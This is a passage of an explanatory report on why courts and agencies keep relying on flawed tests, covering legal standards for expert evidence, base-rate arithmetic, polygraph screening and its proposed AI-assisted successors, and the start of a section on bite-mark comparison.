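# Why institutions keep trusting flawed tests, and what this predicts for AI outputs

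## How courts and agencies come to trust a test

Courts, government agencies and employers often act on test results they cannot check themselves. A juror may hear that a hair from a crime scene matches the defendant's, or a university official may receive a score from software that estimates whether AI wrote a student's essay. The person deciding usually knows little more than which procedure produced the result and what qualifications the examiner or vendor has.

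In the United States, several forensic methods kept this kind of trust for decades without good evidence that they worked. DNA analysis, which came into courtrooms in the late 1980s, exposed the problem. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a review by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), reports that re-examining old cases with DNA had exonerated 342 defendants by 2016, and that roughly half of those cases had relied in part on expert testimony that used methods nobody had seriously tested or that made invalid claims of accuracy.

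### Why deference is often reasonable

Institutional deference means acting on a method's result without re-examining the reasons to trust the method. It usually accompanies procedural authority, the standing a result has because it comes from an accepted procedure, certified examiner, rule or precedent, regardless of its accuracy. Results with full procedural authority may be nearly always right or often wrong, and the paperwork will look the same in either case.

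Much deference is sensible. Nobody can re-derive the chemistry of a blood-alcohol test each time the police arrest a driver. The Supreme Court wrote in 1993 that the law "must resolve disputes finally and quickly", while scientists can go on revising. Deference also makes rulings more consistent. If every judge evaluated a test from scratch, two defendants facing the same kind of evidence on the same day could get opposite rulings. And the alternative to a test may be worse. PCAST notes that before chemical tests for intoxication, courts depended on police officers' accounts of how a person behaved and whether his breath smelled of drink. A court that waited for a perfect chemical test would have continued to rely on those accounts.

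Jurors have little choice but to defer to experts. Suppose an expert testifies that a certain stretch of a certain gene is exactly 174 units long in two DNA samples. More than 99.9 percent of people have a stretch of that length, but a juror has no way of knowing this, so the match sounds like a striking coincidence. Most people also assume that somebody has already checked the methods. Koehler (2018), in *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence*, put three false statements to 322 Americans eligible for jury service, and more than four in five judged each one true. One of the statements was that scientific tests provide a reliable basis for estimating the accuracy of most forensic methods used in court.

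Judges have sometimes openly defended deference to long-used methods. In *United States v. Crisp* (2003), a federal appeals court wrote that more research on fingerprints would be welcome, but that keeping them out of court until it arrived would "make the best the enemy of the good". *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009), a National Academy of Sciences review ordered by Congress, cited the passage as a sign of courts' reluctance to insist on research. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) later judged fingerprint comparison a valid method, though with more false matches than jurors would expect. But the court's argument would also have justified admitting a worthless method with an equally long history in court.

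The hard question is what an institution does when new evidence undermines a method it has trusted, or when someone points out that there was never much evidence for it. The history of DNA analysis offers one good answer. Early enthusiasts called it infallible, but the first laboratories had no validated procedure for declaring a match, and in a 1989 New York case the court ruled the DNA evidence inadmissible. Scientists from inside and outside forensics then developed reliable procedures, and people now judge other forensic methods against the analysis of DNA from a single person.

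### What the accuracy of a test means

To measure a test's accuracy, researchers need cases whose correct answer, or ground truth, they know independently of the test. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test flags. The false positive rate is the share of innocent or negative cases that it flags. A juror or an employer cannot tell from these two figures alone how likely a particular flagged person is to be a true case. That probability is the positive predictive value, and it depends on both the test and the base rate, which is the share of true cases in the population tested.

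Suppose an agency tests 1,000 people, 20 of whom are true cases (a base rate of 2 percent). The test has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Negative cases | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The test gives the right answer for 949 of 1,000 people, so its seller could honestly advertise 95 percent accuracy. But only 18 of the 67 people it flags are true cases, so its positive predictive value is 27 percent. If half of the 1,000 people were true cases, the same test would flag 450 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and its positive predictive value would rise to 95 percent.

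PCAST's general formula for the positive predictive value uses two numbers. The first, which statisticians call the Bayes factor, is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, here 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. The second is the share of negative cases divided by the share of true ones, here 0.98 / 0.02 = 49. The positive predictive value is then 18 / (18 + 49), the same 27 percent. In a criminal trial the second number is hard to set, because people disagree about how likely the match was before the test. Some statisticians would set it at 1 for a single suspect and at 100,000 for a suspect found by searching a database of 100,000 people. With the test above, the probability that the match is genuine is 95 percent in the first case and about 1 in 5,600 in the second. Some commentators would therefore give jurors the sensitivity and the false positive rate and let them weigh these against the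 other evidence. PCAST adds that a method's false positive rate should certainly be below 5 percent, and perhaps well below, before a court relies on the method.

These figures describe a method in general, but a laboratory can still make mistakes in a particular case, so there are two kinds of validity. Foundational validity requires evidence from suitable studies that a method can do what is claimed for it, with a known error rate. Validity as applied requires evidence that the laboratory carried out the method properly in the case at hand and did not overstate the result. DNA analysis of a single person's sample has foundational validity, but if a technician swaps two tubes, the result lacks validity as applied.

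### The judge as gatekeeper

For most of the twentieth century, the usual American rule for scientific evidence came from a lie-detector case, *Frye v. United States* (1923). The defence offered the results of a blood-pressure test for deception, a forerunner of the polygraph. The appeals court in Washington ruled that a technique must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs", and rejected the evidence because physiologists and psychologists had not accepted the test.

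Much then depended on what counted as the field. The federal judge Jed Rakoff wrote in a 2019 essay in The New York Review of Books that if most fingerprint examiners thought fingerprint comparison reliable, most courts took that as general acceptance. This let the people who practised a method vouch for it. The legal scholar Michael Saks, quoted by Giannelli (2018) in *Forensic Science*, observed that such a rule cannot keep out astrology.

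The Supreme Court replaced *Frye* in the federal courts with *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Under *Daubert* the trial judge is a gatekeeper who must decide whether the method behind an expert's testimony is scientifically valid. The Court listed five things a judge might consider:

- whether anyone can test the technique, and has
- whether it has been through peer review and publication
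- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control how people carry it out
- how widely the relevant scientists accept it

Giannelli argues that the other *Daubert* factors depend on testing, because an untested method has no error rate to report and isn't worth accepting. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended the reliability requirement to all expert testimony, scientific or not, and a 2000 amendment added the requirement to Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. About forty jurisdictions now follow some version of *Daubert*, while a few still use *Frye*.

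Rule 702 changed again on December 1, 2023. Daniel Capra, a law professor and the long-serving reporter to the committee that drafts the evidence rules, tells the story in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024). Many judges had been treating a thin factual basis, or a sloppy application of the method, as something for the jury to weigh rather than as a reason to exclude the expert. The party offering the expert must now show the judge that it is "more likely than not" that four conditions hold: the testimony will help the jury, it rests on sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable principles and methods, and the opinion itself reflects a reliable application of them to the case. The last condition aims at experts who claim more than their method can support. Capra had drafted an outright ban on overstatement, but the Department of Justice opposed it and other committee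 members feared endless quarrels over wording. What survived was the milder text, with an official note advising forensic experts to avoid claims of absolute certainty when their method is subjective. (A later proposal, Rule 707, concerns the output of machines.)

The *Daubert* standard is demanding on paper, but in criminal cases courts have mostly let expert evidence in. It leaves trial judges wide discretion, and appeals courts overturn their rulings only when they abuse it. Rakoff reports that challenges to experts succeeded in a notable share of civil cases and almost never in criminal ones. He attributes this partly to money, because most criminal defendants are poor and many jurisdictions will not pay for an expert to contest the prosecution's. Another reason he gives is that many state judges are former prosecutors who offered the same kind of evidence, most must win elections, and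 nearly all have too many cases to hold a thorough hearing.

### The scientific standard

Both reviews set out what a scientist would want to know before trusting forensic evidence. The National Academy of Sciences committee asked two questions of any forensic discipline: how far it rests on a reliable scientific method for analysing evidence accurately, and how far its practitioners depend on human interpretation that error, bias or poor procedure could taint. Its general conclusion was that only nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to connect evidence to a specific person or source consistently and with a high degree of certainty. Laboratory fields such as toxicology generally had a stronger scientific basis than those in which an expert judges a pattern by eye. The committee did not examine each discipline in detail, and the National Academies' news release *'Badly Fragmented'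 Forensic Science System Needs Overhaul* (2009) stressed that the committee took no position on which methods courts should admit. But the committee called the courts "utterly ineffective" in dealing with the problem.

Seven years later, PCAST examined a narrower subject, the methods that compare features of two samples to judge whether they share a source, and set a stricter test. A method must be repeatable (the same examiner gets the same result again), reproducible (different examiners agree) and accurate, all at measured levels. Where the comparison depends on an examiner's judgment, PCAST accepted only "black-box" studies as evidence, in which many examiners judge many samples whose true source the researchers know, and the researchers count the mistakes. It wanted several such studies by separate groups, run or overseen by people with no stake in the outcome.

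Few methods met PCAST's standard. DNA analysis did for samples from one person and simple mixtures from two. Fingerprint comparison did too, although its false positive rate could be as high as 1 in 306 according to one of the two adequate studies and 1 in 18 according to the other. Firearms analysis had only one suitable study, and PCAST required more than one. Matching a shoeprint to a particular shoe by its nicks and scratches had none. According to PCAST, most of these methods had been assumed to be valid without anyone establishing that they were.

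Prosecutors, the FBI and forensic societies objected strongly. According to Koehler, the National District Attorneys Association accused PCAST of ignoring large bodies of research, and argued that forensic methods are partly "technical" or "specialized" knowledge and so need not meet a scientific standard. That second argument is hard to sustain under *Kumho Tire*, which requires technical experts to be reliable too, though judges have latitude in how they check. A deeper disagreement was over whether examiners' long experience should count as evidence of reliability, as several forensic bodies held. PCAST replied that examiners in real cases seldom learn the right answer, so they cannot know how often they are wrong or improve by correcting their mistakes. None of the objections Koehler reports resolves this problem.

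### Outside the courtroom

Rule 702 governs expert testimony in federal court. It doesn't apply to a detective deciding whom to watch, an agency deciding whom to clear for secret work, or a company buying software to sort job applicants. Other laws, such as those on discrimination, may constrain them, but they can start using a test without first showing a judge its error rate. PCAST accepted a looser standard for investigations, where exploratory methods may supply leads, and kept the higher standard for trials.

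Separate standards for leads and trial evidence work if investigators treat a lead as unconfirmed. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, FBI examiners wrongly matched a fingerprint on a bag of detonators to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The FBI put him under round-the-clock surveillance, searched his home and office, and had him jailed. Two weeks later, the Spanish authorities announced that the print belonged to another man. Prosecutors never charged Mayfield, so the match never had to meet the standard for trial evidence.

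Using a technique outside court can also help it become accepted as evidence. Rakoff points out that most forensic techniques began as aids to police work, with no claim to be hard science, and prosecutors started offering the results as evidence early in the twentieth century. By the time a court asked whether a technique had general acceptance, a body of practitioners could already have accepted it.

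### Three methods and what kept them in use

The polygraph records signs such as pulse, breathing and sweating while a person answers questions, and examiners claim to tell from these whether the person is lying. Bite-mark examiners compared a mark, often on a victim's skin, with a suspect's teeth, and claimed they could identify the suspect as the biter or rule the suspect out. Hair examiners claimed they could tell from a hair's features under a microscope whether it could have come from a particular person.

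Several mechanisms might explain why institutions kept relying on flawed tests, since the tests' accuracy does not. A test can be useful even if it is inaccurate, for example if people confess when they face it. Courts can follow earlier rulings in which no judge examined the method. Errors can go unnoticed because nobody learns the ground truth, and the published accuracy figures can come from people who sell or practise the method. A human reviewer who is meant to catch mistakes can simply accept the result. Most of these mechanisms do not require a courtroom or a human examiner, so they could also operate when an agency or firm acts on an AI system's output. Institutions can also make the opposite mistake and refuse a system that is more accurate than the people it would replace.

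## The polygraph: a test kept for reasons other than accuracy

The federal government still gives tens of thousands of polygraph tests a year to screen its staff, a century after *Frye* kept the polygraph's forerunner out of court. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the technology has barely changed since the 1920s and that courts rarely admit the results. A person can still lose a security clearance because of those results.

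### From questions to a score

Polygraph examiners in criminal investigations usually use the comparison question test. Suppose someone has stolen cash from an office safe, and an employee agrees to take the test. The examiner begins with a long interview and goes through every question in advance. The examiner then fits tubes around the chest and abdomen to record breathing, a cuff on the arm to record blood pressure and pulse, and electrodes on the fingers to record sweating.

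Relevant questions are about the crime itself, such as "Did you take the money from the safe?" Comparison questions are about similar but less specific misdeeds, such as "Before this year, did you ever take something that wasn't yours?" The examiner also asks neutral questions, like what day of the week it is, to let the person's physical responses settle.

Almost everyone has taken something that wasn't theirs. But the examiner has spent part of the interview implying that an honest person would answer no to the comparison question, and most people do. The examiner wants that answer because the method depends on a denial that makes the employee uneasy. (In another version, the examiner tells the employee to lie on these questions.) The employee then answers the whole list several times, with a pause after each question.

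The scoring assumes that a thief will react more to the question about the safe, while an innocent employee will worry more about the comparison question. On a common seven-point scale, the examiner compares the two reactions in each recording and scores the difference from −3 (a much bigger reaction to the relevant question) to +3 (a much bigger reaction to the comparison question). An employee who sweats far more at the question about the safe, but whose breathing changes equally at both, gets −3 for sweating and 0 for breathing. The examiner adds up the scores across recordings, questions and repetitions. In a typical scheme, +6 or more is a pass, −6 or less is a fail, and anything in between is inconclusive.

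The examiner measures arousal and infers lying from it. The psychologist David Lykken criticised that inference throughout his career. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he explained that no pattern of bodily responses occurs only when people lie. An innocent employee knows as well as the thief which question could get him fired, and may react to it for that reason. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the most thorough review of the method, cites evidence that truthful people may react the way examiners expect liars to if they belong to a stigmatised group or others already believe them guilty. Guilty people can also manipulate the recording. Biting their tongue or doing hard sums during the comparison questions may enlarge their reactions there, and in some laboratory conditions such tricks have let liars pass.

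Lykken did see a use for the polygraph in detecting "guilty knowledge". The examiner offers several versions of a detail that only the culprit would recognise, such as the colour of the envelope that held the cash, and looks for a reaction to the right one. Researchers now call this a concealed information test. Its rationale is clearer than that of the standard polygraph test, but the examiner must already know such a detail about a particular crime, so it cannot screen staff for offences nobody has discovered.

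The comparison question test has another problem when it is used for screening. The examiner has no crime to ask about, so he or she has to ask something like "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" That question is nearly as vague as a comparison question, so the contrast between the two is harder to interpret. The employee also may not know the true answer. In the National Research Council's example, someone who goes to the bathroom and leaves a classified computer without a secure screen saver must decide whether that counts as a security violation. The council found no agency with clear, stable criteria for judging answers to such questions.

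### What the studies found

The council found only 57 studies good enough to measure accuracy, and most of the relevant research fell below the quality that federal science agencies normally fund. Fifty of these studies were laboratory experiments, which produced 52 datasets covering 3,099 tests. The people tested were typically students, military trainees or other volunteers, some of whom had committed a mock crime. The other seven studies used real case files.

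An examiner can catch more liars by failing people on weaker signs of deception, but will then fail more truthful people too. The council therefore used an accuracy index that covers every possible pass mark. The index is the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as the pass mark moves. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen liar's chart looks more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person's. Coin-tossing would score 0.5 and a perfect test 1.

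The median index in the laboratory datasets was 0.86, and the middle half ran from 0.81 to 0.91. The index is not the percentage of correct results, which also depends on the pass mark and the base rate. The council concluded that tests about a specific incident could distinguish lies from truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection". Where about 10 percent of truthful people failed, the share of liars who failed ranged from 43 to 100 percent across studies.

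The council thought even these figures were probably too high for real investigations. Laboratory examiners work in uniform conditions, soon after the event, with well-maintained equipment and volunteers who risk little by failing. For similar reasons, medical tests usually perform worse in general use than in their first trials. The seven field studies had a slightly higher median, 0.89, but they often took a confession as proof of guilt, and the test itself can prompt a confession. In theory, higher stakes might make the test more accurate by frightening the guilty more, or less accurate by frightening the innocent. The council found too little data to say which, but it concluded that screening was almost certainly less accurate than testing about a specific incident.

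The council considered a hypothetical agency with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and generously assumed an index of 0.90. The first two columns below give its results for a sensitive pass mark, which catches most spies, and a strict one, which clears most loyal staff. The last column shows results for the sensitive pass mark with 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty.

| | Staff, sensitive pass mark | Staff, strict pass mark | Suspects, half guilty |
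|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty people who fail | 8 | 2 | 4,000 |
| Guilty people who pass | 2 | 8 | 1,000 |
| Innocent people who fail | 1,598 | 39 | 800 |
| Innocent people who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 | 4,200 |
| Share of failures who are guilty | 0.5% | 4.9% | 83% |

At the sensitive pass mark, the test flags 80 percent of spies and 16 percent of loyal employees, so a spy is five times as likely to be flagged (a Bayes factor of 0.80 / 0.16 = 5). Because there are 999 loyal employees for every spy, about 1 in 200 flagged employees is a spy (a positive predictive value of 5 / (5 + 999)). The strict pass mark gives the right result for 99.5 percent of employees but clears eight of the ten spies. Clearing everyone without a test would give the right result for 99.9 percent.

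A detective with a short list of suspects could learn something from a failed test, although one in six people who failed would still be innocent. An agency screening thousands of employees would learn very little about any one of them. The council found that polygraph screening gave the Department of Energy, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons, an unacceptable choice between falsely accusing too many loyal employees and missing too many serious security threats. It judged the polygraph too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on when screening staff.

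### The reply from polygraph examiners

Examiners and the researchers who support them claim about 90 percent accuracy. In a 2011 survey, the American Polygraph Association, the examiners' professional body, reported about 89 percent accuracy for tests about a single incident, excluding the roughly 11 percent of tests that were inconclusive. Vance MacLaren, writing in the journal *Polygraph*, also defended screening, judging that it made a valuable contribution to national security as practiced at the time.

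The claim of 90 percent is not wildly out of line with the studies the council reviewed. The real dispute is whether those studies resemble the tests that agencies give. In 2019 the psychologists William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar published an update of the council's review in the journal *Law and Human Behavior*. They found that the quality of the research had changed little since 2003, and that the council's conclusions still stood. They gave little weight to the high figures from field studies that relied on confessions. (Relations between the two camps are poor. In CREST's *The Polygraph*, a deception researcher recalls arranging a dinner with Ben-Shakhar and Charles Honts, a prominent defender of the comparison question test. Ben-Shakhar saw Honts in the lobby and left.)

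The dispute matters less for screening than it seems. Suppose the examiners are right and the test correctly classifies 90 percent of spies and 90 percent of loyal staff. Among the same 10,000 employees, 9 of the 10 spies and 999 loyal people would fail, so more than 99 percent of the failures would still be mistakes.

### What agencies get from it

FAS reported that the Defense Department's polygraph tests had more than doubled in a decade, to over 43,000 in one year, most of them to screen staff. Agencies have reasons to keep the polygraph that don't depend on its accuracy. One is that people confess during the test. When a chart shows a "significant response", the examiner asks the person to explain it, and many then volunteer damaging information about themselves. Another reason is deterrence. *Deterring Leaks Through Polygraph Testing* (Aftergood, 2013) reports that in 2012 the director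 of national intelligence, James Clapper, told agencies that used the polygraph to discuss leaks before the test. A recorded test also gives an agency something to cite if it later has to defend a decision to clear someone.

Admissions can be useful even if the chart that prompted them was meaningless, because investigators can check what the person said. But the pressure to confess comes largely from the person's belief that the machine works, so an informed person will feel less of it. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, made a similar point about the voice stress analyser, which it considered useless. According to FAS (2021), the group remarked that a cardboard box covered in aluminium foil would cost far less and could still persuade people to tell the truth. To credit the polygraph with the admissions, an agency would need to compare polygraph sessions with equally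 long and searching interviews conducted without the machine.

The case for the polygraph as a deterrent is somewhat stronger than the case for it as a detector. If a leaker has an 80 percent chance of failing and an innocent colleague has a 16 percent chance, leaking makes failure much more likely, so the test can deter even someone who knows exactly how weak it is. The deterrent is weakest against trained spies who have practised ways to beat the test, and they are the people a security agency most needs to deter. The National Research Council accepted that polygraph screening probably has some value for deterring violations and eliciting admissions, but warned agencies not to rely on it for detection.

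An official who followed the rules can point to a passed polygraph as a defensible record, even if nobody believes in the test. This is a plain example of procedural authority. But a passed test can also give false reassurance. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991 while selling secrets to Moscow. The council warned that overconfidence in the polygraph could lead agencies to relax their other checks, and that false alarms could drive out skilled staff.

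None of these benefits makes a failed test evidence of guilt. If an employee fails and then admits to passing documents to a journalist, the agency can look for the documents. If she fails and admits nothing, the agency has only the chart, and in the council's example the chance that she is a spy is about 1 in 200. The council therefore advised agencies that insisted on screening to treat a failure only as a reason to investigate in detail. Doctors often follow a cheap test with a more accurate one, but the polygraph has no accurate second test, so the investigation may end without clearing the employee.

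Practice has often been harsher than this advice. John Sullivan, a career CIA polygraph examiner, writes in *CIA and the Polygraph* (2017) that the test was most often the deciding factor in whether an applicant got a security clearance, and that the lack of a workable appeal added to the controversy. Official language can obscure the consequences. In Federal News Network's *Why agencies still use polygraphs and what a recent failure means* (2026), a guest discussing an official who had reportedly not passed said that nobody really fails a polygraph, because the only possible results are detection and non-detection.

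An agency might answer that refusing an applicant is not a punishment, and that with many good candidates for each post, it can turn away hundreds of loyal ones to keep out a single spy. That argument has some force for applicants, at least from the agency's side, but it is much weaker for a physicist with twenty years' experience. It could also defend almost any crude filter that rejects spies at a higher rate than loyal people, and it doesn't justify telling anyone that the rejected person lied.

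Believing in the polygraph makes people more likely to confess, so an agency that values confessions has a reason not to publicise how often the test is wrong. Withholding this information can also lead the agency's own managers to overestimate the test's accuracy.

### Where the polygraph lost ground

Courts were the least receptive to the polygraph. In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), airman Edward Scheffer wanted his court-martial to hear that he had passed an Air Force polygraph test in which he denied using drugs, although his urine sample contained methamphetamine. The Supreme Court upheld a military rule that banned all polygraph evidence, partly because there is "no way to know in a particular case" whether the examiner's conclusion is accurate (quoted by FAS). Most American courts exclude the polygraph or admit it only when both sides agree, although New Mexico is an exception.

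Justice Anthony Kennedy and three colleagues agreed with the result in *Scheffer* but found it inconsistent for the government to stress the inaccuracy of polygraphs in court while relying on them heavily for vital security decisions. The main opinion replied that screening has less severe consequences than a criminal trial. That is often true, and a criminal court rightly demands more proof. But the research supports the polygraph better for investigating a specific crime with plausible suspects than for general screening. On accuracy alone, the police have a better case for using it than the agencies that screen employees for spies.

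Congress had already barred most private employers from requiring lie detector tests or punishing people who refuse them, in the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988. The Act makes exceptions for some security and pharmaceutical firms, and for employees whom an employer reasonably suspects of involvement in a theft or similar loss. Even then, an employer cannot dismiss someone on the test result alone. The Act does not cover federal, state or local government, which let the Pentagon keep using the test.

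The Department of Energy began testing staff at its nuclear laboratories after a spying scandal in the late 1990s. Senior scientists at one of them, Sandia, warned in 1999 that the tests would probably make the country less secure. After the council's review, the department at first proposed to keep its programme, but in 2006 it ended the routine screening of applicants and staff. It kept the polygraph mainly for people whose background review had raised a specific concern, though it also tested some at random. The CIA and other security agencies continued to use it for screening.

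### The Pentagon's leak tests

In 2025, Pentagon officials used polygraph tests to look for people who had talked to the press. The Washington Post reported that the White House told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to stop after an adviser who might soon have had to take a test complained to senior officials (summarised in Macias, *White House orders Hegseth to stop polygraphs on Pentagon staff*, July 2025). That autumn, the Pentagon was planning random polygraph tests for headquarters staff, including many top officials (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

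In the late summer of 2026, some of the highest-ranking people in the American military took polygraph tests, officials confirmed to CBS News for *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information*. Investigators wanted to know who had told news outlets that the war with Iran was depleting American weapons stockpiles. *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (Loving, 2026) describes the search.

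A leak investigation is closer to the research than ordinary screening is, because the examiner can ask about a particular disclosure, but the base rate is still a problem. Suppose one of 50 officers was the leaker and the test performed as well as in the council's generous example. The leaker would have an 80 percent chance of failing, and about eight of the 49 innocent officers would fail. Any officer who failed would have roughly a 9 percent chance of being the leaker. If the leaker was not among the 50, every failure would be a false positive.

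### Polygraph Next

The Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs background checks for the federal government, has also asked for $30.3 million over five years for a new polygraph programme called Polygraph+ or Polygraph Next. *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff* (Stanciuc, 2026) found that $6.42 million of this was in the 2027 budget request, which Congress had not approved by late September. The programme would include scoring by AI and machine learning, software to help examiners decide, and "standoff sensing" (taking bodily readings without attaching anything to the person). The agency intends to use the tools to vet staff and detect insider threats.

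Some of the hardware already exists as prototypes. In 2023 a Pentagon innovation unit chose two companies to build them. Presage Technologies says it can measure heart and breathing rates with ordinary cameras. Altec Research tracks head movement, facial skin temperature and pore activity.

It is less clear what the AI would do. Declassified slides and earlier official statements described tools that would analyse text, voices and faces to estimate trustworthiness. When Defense News asked about them, DCSA replied at the end of September that "active research and development" in its effort to modernise the polygraph did not include generative AI or large language models. It also ruled out coding facial expressions and analysing fleeting "micro-expressions" or voices, but said it would keep monitoring the excluded technologies in case they proved useful later. Sternstein (2026), in *Has the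 Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*, notes that the agency did not address other AI models, shown in the slides, that search spoken and written language for signs of deception. The agency's statement also does not rule out the software described in the budget request, which uses machine learning to score pulse, breathing or sweat.

Such software could help in a limited way by scoring every chart by the same rule. Two examiners can read the same chart differently, and an examiner who already suspects someone may conduct the test differently. But the National Research Council thought the main problem was the body's responses themselves, and expected further investment in technique and interpretation to bring only modest gains. Measuring an innocent officer's fear more exactly would not show whether the officer was lying. To train and test the software, developers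 would also need many charts from real screening for which they knew who had lied, and spies who pass the test rarely reveal themselves.

The agency's experience with EyeDetect suggests how a successor can advance without that evidence. EyeDetect, made by Converus, tracks people's pupils and eye movements as they answer questions on a screen, and produces a credibility score. According to Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon's vetting modernization*, researchers first asked whether such measurements could reveal deception as reliably as a polygraph. By 2022 the technology was in live trials at the Defense Intelligence Agency, where testing gave "mixed results". The Pentagon's credibility assessment centre then commissioned Oak Ridge National Laboratory to build a government-owned scoring algorithm, Congress added $3 million, and university groups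 took on field trials.

Mixed results can justify more research, and DCSA says it will give the findings to decision makers before any future use. But matching the polygraph is a low standard for a screening tool. Answering critics in The Intercept (2023), Converus argued that if bodily changes had no correlation with deception, nobody could tell truthful people from deceptive ones. The council had accepted such a correlation in 2003, though, and still found the polygraph unfit for screening.

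New methods of detecting deception also join the administrative system built for the polygraph. FAS's *DoD Adds "Credibility Assessment" to Polygraph Program* (2007) reported that a Pentagon directive that year had brought other ways of detecting deception into the polygraph programme under the name "credibility assessment", defined to cover "existing as well as potential techniques". *DCSA Takes Operational Control of Credibility Assessment Service Center* (Leishman, 2021) describes how DCSA took over the government's centre for polygraph research and training, which also handles other methods of judging truthfulness. An eye tracker or camera that enters this system would already have trained operators, a budget and managers used to acting on such results. The council had wanted a large part of the research to go to an organisation with no operational duty to detect lies and no commitment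 to a particular technique.

Some officials and practitioners defend the polygraph because they see nothing to replace it. In a January 2026 interview posted by the law firm Tully Legal, the speaker said agencies were "stuck with it" as the only tool they had, and predicted that AI would create a better one. But DCSA already has other tools, including continuous checks of criminal and other records. A senior official said in 2024 that these checks revealed potentially damaging information about secret-clearance holders seven years and one month sooner than the old periodic reviews did. An arrest record can also be wrong or irrelevant, but an investigator can check it.

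The polygraph's official standing does not yet extend to every use of newer deception tests. Biometric Update found that, as of 2025, neither of the two main directives, one on reporting by cleared staff and the other on clearance decisions, authorised officials to use eye movements or an algorithm's deception score as evidence for granting or refusing a clearance. Officials issued a separate directive to add social media to background checks, and the publication expects they would probably need another for this kind of data. DCSA referred questions about such a change to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which writes the rules.

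## Bite marks: how precedent took the place of proof

American courts mostly kept the polygraph out of criminal trials, but over the same decades they admitted bite-mark comparison, which had much less research behind it. Giannelli found that bite-mark evidence had appeared in hundreds of trials, many of them death-penalty cases, and that no reported decision had rejected it. Morgan (2024), in *Once Bitten, Courts Aren’t Shy About Using Bitemark Testimony Again and Again*, reports that no American court had yet ruled it inadmissible.

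### What a forensic dentist does

Forensic dentists, or odontologists, also identify the dead, and their method for this works well. After a plane crash, they compare a body's teeth with dental records and X-rays. They may have 32 teeth, each with five surfaces, along with fillings, crowns and root canals. A bite mark usually shows only the edges of six to eight front teeth, recorded in bruised or torn skin.

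Suppose a murder victim has a curved bruise on her arm. A forensic dentist first decides whether it is a bite by looking for two facing arcs, one from each jaw, and for the marks of individual teeth. He photographs the bruise beside a ruler and swabs it for saliva. He makes a cast of the suspect's teeth, traces their biting edges onto a transparent sheet, by hand or with a computer, and lays the tracing over a life-size photograph of the bruise. He compares the width of the arch and the spacing and rotation of the teeth, and looks for oddities such as a chip or a gap. He has no accepted standard for how many features must agree, or for how much disagreement he may attribute to distortion of the skin.

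For decades, dentists could tell juries that a suspect's teeth matched a bite mark. The American Board of Forensic Odontology (ABFO), which certifies examiners in the United States, now allows them only three conclusions: the person is excluded as the biter, the person is not excluded, or the comparison is inconclusive.

### Three premises

Bite mark analysis assumes that people's front teeth differ enough to tell them apart, that skin records these differences accurately, and that examiners can interpret the marks. *Bitemark Analysis* (Sauerwein, Butler and colleagues, 2022), a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), considered more than 400 sources and concluded that the data supported none of these assumptions. NIST published the final version in March 2023 with only minor changes.

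The claim that teeth are unique draws heavily on a 1984 study by Rawson and colleagues. From 397 wax bites, they estimated that the teeth of the lower jaw could take about six trillion different arrangements, and concluded that a match on five teeth would be enough to identify someone. Such large numbers come from multiplying the possible positions of each tooth. If each of six teeth could sit in 100 distinguishable positions, there would be 100⁶, or a trillion, arrangements. But the chance of a coincidental match is one in a trillion only if all the positions are equally common and each tooth's position is independent of the others. Real teeth crowd their neighbours, and some arrangements are common. In 2011, Mary Bush and colleagues repeated the analysis and examined scans of 344 dental casts. They found that tooth positions were unevenly distributed and that similar sets of teeth were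 more common than the 1984 figures implied.

A British dentist, Ron Fearnhead, had seen the problem in 1960. He matched models of teeth to bites in cheese, apples and chocolate, and found that the teeth of someone outside the experiment fitted one of the bites just as well. He concluded that courts should never admit identifications from tooth marks in flesh.

Skin records bite marks much less accurately than cheese does. It stretches during the bite, then swells, bruises and heals. In a 2015 experiment, Lewis and Marroquin pressed dental stamps onto the shoulders of 40 volunteers who held their arms in one of four positions. The apparent width of a tooth changed by as much as 54 percent and the width of the arch by as much as 42 percent. The distortion also varied within a single mark, so an examiner could not correct it by resizing the photograph. Bush's group used a mechanical jaw with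 one set of teeth to bite cadaver skin 23 times, and no two marks were the same.

Defenders rightly object that dead skin doesn't bruise and that a hinged machine doesn't move like a jaw. But Sauerwein and colleagues point out that the cadaver studies also removed the struggling, swelling and healing that distort real bites, so they probably made the method look more accurate than it is. Even without those distortions, researchers in one study could not exclude up to 16 percent of the unrelated people whose teeth they used for comparison.

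### Is it a bite at all?

The ABFO set out to show that examiners could interpret bite marks. After the National Academy of Sciences criticised the field in 2009, the board drew up a decision tree, a flow chart for examiners to follow. Adam Freeman, who sat on its executive board, and Iain Pretty, a critic of bite-mark analysis, then tested its first steps. They contacted 103 certified examiners and used a website to show them photographs of 100 injuries, some of them suspected bites and others different patterned injuries, with no information about the cases. Thirty-nine examiners, with an average of 20 years' experience, completed all 100 (Freeman and Pretty, 2015, *Construct Validity of Bitemark Assessments Using the ABFO Bitemark Decision Tree*).

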